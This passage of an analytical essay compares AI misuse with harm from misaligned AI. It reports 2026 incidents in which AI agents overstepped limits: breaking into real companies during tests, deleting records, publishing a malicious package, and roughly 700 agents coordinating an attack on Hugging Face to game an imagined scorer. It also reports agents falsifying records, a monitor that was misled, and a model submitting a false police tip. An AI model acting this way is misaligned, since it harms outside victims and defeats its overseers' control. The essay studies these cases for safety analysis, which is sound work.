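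The record of misuse lags behind what AI can do. In the known cases, people used systems that were less capable than the best available, and cheaper or open-weight models will probably match those systems before long. A lack of known misuse of the strongest models can't show how dangerous they would be with weaker protections.

Nobody has publicly attributed a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack to help from AI. Biosecurity experts quoted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* still discuss one as a future danger, and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman says there is no scientific consensus yet on the level of risk. Former members of Boko Haram, whose insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people over 17 years, say that AI helped to plan raids, but Juelich's study can't establish whether the advice made any raid deadlier.

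The absence of a biological attack is only slightly reassuring. Even if AI had already raised the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic as much as Righetti thinks it might, about 99 years in 100 would still pass without one.

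## Harmful incidents without a malicious user

Judging whether misuse is the main danger from near-human AI requires comparing the record of misuse with the harm AI systems do when nobody wants them to. There was little public evidence about such harm until the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. In October, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

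### Claude's break-ins

Anthropic described three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). All four began as exercises in which a model had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and didn't say which systems were off limits. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, the models did have internet access, and nobody noticed.

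In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four runs. It took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, and deleted records. The model's written reasoning shows it recognised the company as real in all four runs, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model took hundreds of steps to open an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the roughly one hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages. One company's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

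An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. In the fourth case, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task. Anthropic hasn't yet studied that case in as much depth as the others.

Anthropic's explanation changed within two months. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had good reason to think they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blames two forms of misalignment as well as the open connection. One is "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is "recklessness", in which it pursues a task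 even when this could do harm. Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company also told Congress that the misconfiguration was the best explanation and later walked this back.

### Similar cases at Meta, Google and AISI

Meta said that a misconfiguration by the same testing partner, Irregular, gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model exploited a security flaw in another organisation's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The News reported that Irregular told Reuters the fault was the same one Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from its test environment. Meta published almost nothing else. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls Meta's statement brief and vague, so outsiders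 can't tell whether the model recognised that its target was real.

Google also confirmed that one of its models had entered real systems during tests. The Indian Express reported this in September under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on live websites and services, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Unintended internet access therefore can't explain every incident.

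### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. Each agent's instructions were to attack one program through one particular flaw, and included a warning that any other approach would fail. OpenAI meant the agents to work offline and separately, but its models found their own way onto the internet.

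Staff from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

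According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on other online services, one of them to store data.

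OpenAI's first explanation was that the models had been "hyperfocused" on the test. Its August report also describes a habit of cheating that training had reinforced, persistence at hopeless tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

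Some agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A second stopped, then started again when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Many already had the answer they needed, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

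People at OpenAI made mistakes too. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in July didn't understand what it meant. OpenAI also ran the test without the monitoring it uses on most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

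### A false tip to the police

The October case required hardly any technical skill. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid filling in forms. On 18 July, the model opened a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a message from an invented witness, who recalled seeing someone matching the description nearby.

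The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. The police told CBS News that there was no break-in either (*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October.

In another case from the same report, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it found to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Persistence doesn't explain the false tip very well, because no instruction clearly restricted the model. A better explanation is that the model treated the tip form for a murder inquiry as another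 form to practise on.

### Expert hacking with poor judgement

These incidents are real examples of something like the Golem problem. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws and combined them to get into a well-resourced company's systems, which is the kind of work skilled specialists do. The same agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist.

Mythos 5 showed especially poor judgement about whether its surroundings were real. It argued that the date, 2026, proved they were staged. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised much earlier that the exercise had gone wrong.

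Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise the real internet and found that it could. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, however, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

A general "human-level" rating could not have predicted this, and even a detailed capability profile might have missed it. An assessor who tested the skill on its own would have given the model a fairly good mark, because the failure appeared only after the model had committed to a plan. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By its 250th action, it did so in only about 15%.

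In other tests, Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to choose that plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it took the harmful step about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. It abandoned its original approach only when the evidence was unambiguous. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

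Overall ability also didn't distinguish the models that stopped from those that didn't. The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, but it ended its own attack. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the same situation.

### Misalignment, mistake or negligence

Most of the incidents had more than one cause:

| Incident | Human error | Mistake by the system | Misalignment |
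|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Open connection, no stated limits | Thought a real company was a permitted target | Some, since it barely questioned this |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Concluded that the internet was simulated | Strong evidence |
| Internal research model | The same | Took the internet for a replica | Weaker evidence |
| Meta's model | Open connection | Unknown | Unknown |
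| OpenAI's agents | Missed warnings, no monitoring | Misunderstood the scoring | Strong evidence |
| False police tip | Loose instructions | Probably | Possible |

Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. Under Shah and colleagues' broad sense of "know", its behaviour counts as misalignment if the cause lies in the model or its training. Anthropic looked for such a cause and found examples of biased reasoning in the training runs, but no single root cause, and the behaviour didn't become more common during training. The model also gave contradictory answers about its beliefs, and was twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its answer was private (27% against 13%). This suggests, but doesn't prove, some awareness.

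Opus 4.7's behaviour is closer to an honest mistake. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

Dividing the blame by percentage doesn't work because several of the causes were necessary. If Irregular's exercises had been offline, Mythos 5 could not have harmed anyone outside them. If the model had stopped at the first good evidence that it was on the real internet, it would have done little damage, even with an open connection. Fixing either problem would have prevented essentially all of the harm, so measuring blame by preventable harm would assign 100% to each.

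A company that calls an incident a configuration error will fix the configuration but may leave the model unchanged. It also has a commercial reason to prefer that label, so it is encouraging that Anthropic revised its account against its own interest and has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

### METR's review of the catastrophic risk

None of these incidents came close to catastrophe. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* gives its best guess that the rating is right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. METR put less weight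 on the models' alignment training and Anthropic's safeguards.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If an AI system is considered safe only because its capabilities are limited, it becomes less safe as they grow. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given year and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries. The yearly risk is one in 10,000. If better skills raise the chance of success to 50%, the risk rises to one in 200. Attempts would have to become 50 times rarer to keep the risk at one in 10,000.

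Alignment seems to be improving, but perhaps not by much. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do it on the real internet. Meanwhile, Mowshowitz reports a METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they used to.

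Safeguards could reduce the risk faster than alignment training does. OpenAI found that running its models with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But developers have to switch these protections on, and they often test new models without them. One of Anthropic's monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

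The Hugging Face intrusion also shows that a single agent's ability is an incomplete guide to what a group of agents can do. The agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and sometimes sacrificed their own chances for the group. This was a small, clumsy version of the collective action that Karnofsky feared from copies of a human-level system. The agents also got in one another's way, and the mistaken belief about the scorer spread through the whole group.

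### How the record compares with recorded misuse

Recorded misuse has done more damage so far than the unintended break-ins. Criminals working with AI have put millions of payment card records online, and spies have taken hundreds of thousands of identity records. The break-ins exposed far less, partly because the agents were working only to complete a test exercise, whereas a thief would sell the data or use it for blackmail. The developers also contacted the victims once they found out.

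The difference in technical skill is much smaller. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who used a group of agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. The Hugging Face intrusion was at least as sophisticated, and OpenAI warns that others may soon use comparable abilities deliberately. The unintended incidents are therefore also evidence about misuse, since they show what agents could do for someone who wanted to break into a system.

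Attackers hide what they do, so investigators have to piece it together from suspicious accounts or traces in a victim's network. When Google found evidence that hackers had used an AI model to write attack code, its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, called the case "the tip of the iceberg" (Quartz, 2026). When an incident is unintended, the developer usually has a complete record, including the model's written reasoning, but somebody has to read it to find the incident.

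Until July, hardly anyone had looked for such incidents. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face detected an intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The disclosure of that intrusion prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found its first three incidents. The two victims it could reach at the time hadn't noticed anything. The review missed a fourth incident, and Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. The cluster of reports in the summer of 2026 therefore reflects when companies looked, as well as when their models misbehaved.

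Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of them. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own records, apparently as tests. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

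### Why counting cases doesn't give shares of risk

Comparing the number of cases of each kind is difficult because there is no natural unit to count. Opus 4.7's attack can be counted as one incident or four runs, and the Hugging Face intrusion as one incident, 700 agents or about 17,600 automated actions. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has two entries for what appears to be the same Meta case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports unauthorised changes to the victim's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage.

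The rate of these incidents is also hard to compare with the rate of misuse, because nobody knows how many people have attempted misuse. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The runs were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

Each category's share of catastrophic risk depends on the rare cases that could become enormous, so even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't reveal it. If there were 100 misuse cases a year, each with a one-in-100-million chance of growing into a catastrophe, and ten unintended incidents, each with a one-in-a-million chance, misuse would account for 91% of the cases but 9% of the catastrophic risk. If the two chances were swapped, misuse would account for 99.9% of the risk. We can't tell from the known incidents which of these is closer to the truth, because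 none of them has caused a catastrophe. The chances also change as models improve. Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* quotes Anthropic's warning that the behaviour behind the false tip and similar cases could do much greater damage in more powerful models.

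## Surveys and forecasts by experts

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so estimates of how likely one is rely partly on judgement. The largest recent panel of experts rated a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks slightly more likely than one from misaligned AI, though the categories overlapped. Forecasters who answered narrower questions about biology gave much lower probabilities.

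### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts in three rounds from September to November 2025, using the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer the same questions anonymously in each round and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Nearly half of those who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine worked at leading AI companies.

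The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios, one in which the world carries on as it is and one in which governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

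| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |
| Fraud and scams | Below 3.44 | Over 5% | 5% to 10% |

Competition between developers (3.49) and false information (3.44) were the other two risks in the top five for severity. Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth, so their ranking by severity means very little.

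The probabilities don't clearly put misuse above misalignment either. The figure for misalignment falls well within the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, which runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The two figures also come from different sets of people, since 84 panellists claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment. Another question allows a fairer comparison because it showed everyone all 24 risks and let them pick the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralisation came second with 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Neither misalignment nor fraud was in the top five.

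A bigger problem is that the category wording mixes misuse with other sources of harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that is good at things like hacking or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident. The risk with the highest probability in the study therefore can't be attributed specifically to misuse or to misalignment. Saeri and colleagues also note that AI help with a bioweapon could count under both this category and the weapons category. "Power centralisation" includes ordinary economic inequality as well as deliberate seizures of power.

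The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks also covers outcomes with fewer than a million deaths, such as a cyberattack that kills nobody but costs $100 billion. The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about events that are easier to check. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete the three core laboratory tasks in the Active Site trial. All 77 made their predictions before anyone knew the results.

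| Median prediction | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Nearly everyone overestimated how well the novices would do, and the virologists, who know the work best, overestimated the most. But the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The virologists were therefore closer on AI's proportional effect, though the superforecasters better judged how hard the work is. The groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for preferring either kind of expert.

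The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Three months later, after learning the trial's results, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters had badly overestimated how much AI would help in the trial, but most of them didn't think this changed the risk of an outbreak much.

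Parry and colleagues also asked how a different trial result would change the forecasts. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. These answers fit a simple model in which about a third of the original risk (0.1 percentage points) grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same. Multiplying that third by five gives a total risk of 0.7%, and multiplying it by ten gives 1.2%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers suggest that they think most of the present risk comes from sources other than untrained people with chatbots. Those sources include laboratory accidents, because the question counts any outbreak that humans cause, intentionally or not.

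The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in the original trial.

A risk of 0.3% a year comes to about 1.5% over five years, roughly a fourteenth of the Delphi panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks. Much of that gap could come from differences in the questions, since the Delphi category includes cyberattacks and conventional weapons and its financial threshold is a tenth as high. The choice of respondents probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

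### Predictions about the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI in the cyber, biological or chemical field will happen. Discussing the paper in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper defined a major event as terrorism that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Antonia Juelich, a co-author, interviewed former members of Boko Haram.

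Casper predicts that the attackers will use either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed model (one whose developer controls all access). Casper reasons that a developer with full control can combine several safeguards, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Investigators would confirm the prediction if they found an open-weight model on the attackers' computers and showed that it had helped. They would refute it if they found that the attack had depended on a well-protected closed model.

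The prediction can be properly tested only if someone rates the safeguards before the attack. Otherwise people will be tempted to call any safeguards that failed "poor", and the prediction could never be proved wrong. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to detect, so investigators could easily miss cases that would prove Casper right.

Casper also expects the harm to come through hacking, biology or chemistry. A bombing or shooting that killed more than 50 people, planned with substantial help from AI, would count against this expectation. It would not contradict the nine predictions by Casper and colleagues, however, because they cover only attacks in those three fields.

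A conventional AI-assisted attack may well come before a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich writes that no known case has reached the level of a mass-casualty attack, but that former Boko Haram members say AI played an important role in learning to weaponise drones. The article also reports that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got viable attack plans from four leading chatbots in November. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

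Casper made a third prediction in the interview, that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open-weight models tend to be about six months behind closed ones. This prediction may not be one of the nine. Testers could check it by giving the models the same tasks under the same conditions. Zero Energy, the UK's hardest simulated network, would not help compare a new model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it. If no open-weight model came close by spring 2027, that would be evidence that the gap is wider in hacking than in general ability.

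Casper thinks that a major attack will happen eventually and that the risk is credible "within months, or a year or two, if not now". CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be cumulative rather than revolutionary, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Both forecasts could be right, because a group that gets slightly better at many things could still pass the 50-casualty mark.

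Expert alarm about terrorism has been wrong before. Bergen (2026) recalls in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that US Vice President Dick Cheney became very concerned after September 2001 about a chemical or biological attack. In the decades that followed, terrorists only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, according to the abstract in Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. Bergen nevertheless thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens, and takes warnings about this more seriously because they come from AI industry leaders, not politicians. This isn't a very good reason, because industry leaders have interests of their own, and the evidence from tests and trials is a better one.

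### Which premises divide the experts

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) looked for the source of these disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. It used several AI models to break each guest's argument into premises and find where opposing arguments conflicted. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

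The study compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and only 11% about values. This is encouraging because evidence can in principle settle the first three kinds.

The comparison, however, is between optimists and pessimists, not between people who fear misuse and people who fear autonomous AI. In its main example, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers rogue superintelligence and AI-made bioweapons both manageable, because AI will improve gradually and defenders will respond with AI of their own. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled permanently, replies that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. Whether countermeasures keep up matters as much for misuse as for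 misalignment, so views on this question separate optimists from pessimists about both risks.

Another premise in the study, which Koçak and colleagues call design versus emergence, comes closer to separating the two worried camps. Some optimists argue that people design AI, so it won't have the drives that evolution gave animals. The most common pessimistic argument is that a misaligned superintelligence will pursue goals with no place for humans. Someone who accepts the design view has little reason to fear AI acting alone, but can still worry that people will misuse it.

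Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes this position. The article, whose two authors claim no special expertise in AI, sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion acted of their own volition, but says governments and criminals could do terrible damage with such tools. Part of this disagreement is about the definition of misalignment. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require volition, so someone could accept everything the article says about consciousness and still count the intrusion as misalignment.

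The 40% figure comes from a podcast's guests rather than a sample of experts, and it might be different in another group. But some of the Delphi panel's comments on misalignment showed a similar division. One expert attributed the harm to human values "imprinted into the model" rather than to the model's own goals.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are almost impossible to score. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.3% and another puts it at 3%. A year without an outbreak favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.997/0.97, or about 1.03. It would take about 84 such years to favour it by ten to one, and AI would be very different by then.

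The institute partly addresses this problem by also asking the same people questions that will soon be resolved. But the people who best predicted the results of the Active Site trial gave outbreak estimates similar to everyone else's, and someone who accurately predicts how novices perform in a laboratory may still misjudge terrorists' motives.

The Delphi estimates are high enough to be tested sooner. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the other six more than 5%. If the world continues as it is, the expected number of categories with a catastrophe by that date is therefore at least two. Correlation between the risks doesn't change this average, but it makes both several catastrophes and none more likely. If none has occurred by then, that would be some evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, unless better precautions explain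 it.

Forecasters can also miss a danger because nobody has thought of it. A list of 24 risks, or a question about one kind of outbreak, can't reveal risks it leaves out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem", and recommends systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios. Scenarios are better for finding risks than for estimating how likely they are, because a vivid scenario can make an event seem more likely than it is.

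These estimates go out of date quickly. The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, before AI agents could take over a well-defended simulated network and before the public learned of the break-ins during tests. The new evidence could reasonably raise the panel's estimates for both misuse and misalignment, and it isn't obvious which should rise more. Asking a panel the same questions every six months would at least show whether its estimates were rising or falling.

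None of the questions in these studies is directly about near-human systems. The Delphi panel rated risk over a period of time, so its answers mix beliefs about how dangerous AI is at each level of capability with beliefs about how fast it will improve. For example, one expert might think AI will stay near the human level until 2030 and put the risk at 20%. Another might think there is an even chance of that, with a 5% risk if it does and a 35% risk if it goes far beyond that level. Both would answer 20%, although the second considers near-human AI only a quarter as dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional questions come closest to separating the two beliefs, because they specify what AI enables a novice to do. A survey could instead specify a whole capability profile, such as expert knowledge of virology combined with poor practical judgement.

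## Danger thresholds, safeguards and access

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that sets at least one capability threshold for each danger the company tracks, and specifies which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold. These safeguards apply even if the model isn't yet "human-level". The companies' own executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, even though a lot of money may depend on releasing it.

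### Thresholds for separate fields

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest account of how a company chooses which dangerous abilities to track. An ability must meet five criteria. It must have a plausible route to harm, and testers must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, by which OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thinks that biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement qualify.

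The selection is different in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026):

| Is there a threshold for... | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under study | Yes |
| Hacking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | No | Exploratory |
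| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned behaviour | Yes | Under study | Yes |

The most surprising gap is that Anthropic, whose models are among the best in the world at hacking, has no hacking threshold. The company filters requests for help with hacking and vets people who want more access, but it has not published a level of hacking ability that would commit it to any particular action.

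OpenAI sets two danger levels in each field. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind won't release a model at one of its critical levels until an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic promises filters, vetted exemptions from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft.

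Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but doesn't commit to this unconditionally itself. Some of its recommendations for the industry used to be its own commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. This argument is reasonable, but every company can make it about the others. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong protections that it can't yet match.

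### Novices and experts in biology

All three companies have biology thresholds, but they describe the people they are worried about differently:

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
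| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | Do without one of the few hundred top specialists it would otherwise need |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | Create a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete all the laboratory work unaided |
| Google DeepMind, critical | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
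| Google DeepMind, tracked | The same | Cause significant but not severe harm |

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for AI that helps novices make known weapons and another for AI that helps experts make new ones. Both use "novice" to mean someone with some technical education, as many participants in the Active Site trial had. Google DeepMind bases its threshold on resources instead of training, so it could cover a skilled biologist with little money. The other two policies don't clearly cover such a person.

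Neither of OpenAI's two thresholds covers a trained biologist who wants to make a known agent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, places a model that only "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of three tiers. Trained people may well benefit from AI models first, so a company that waits for evidence that they help novices could act too late.

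The baseline for measuring a model's added risk also matters. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Both baselines are sensible because, if each new model were compared only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could add up to a very dangerous system without crossing any threshold.

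The wording of a threshold can also change as models approach it. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced a threshold about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with the current one about replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new wording is more precise but looks harder to meet, since a model could make an expert-backed team much faster without replacing its best scientist.

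### What separate thresholds miss

A list of fields leaves out whatever its writers overlooked or chose to exclude. OpenAI tracked persuasion until 2025, then dropped it because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that much of the response to persuasive AI has to come from society, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI's later legal framework lists manipulation as a risk, but without any levels. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is a better defence against manipulation than testing beforehand. That seems right for propaganda campaigns, which are easier to recognise in use than to predict from a test.

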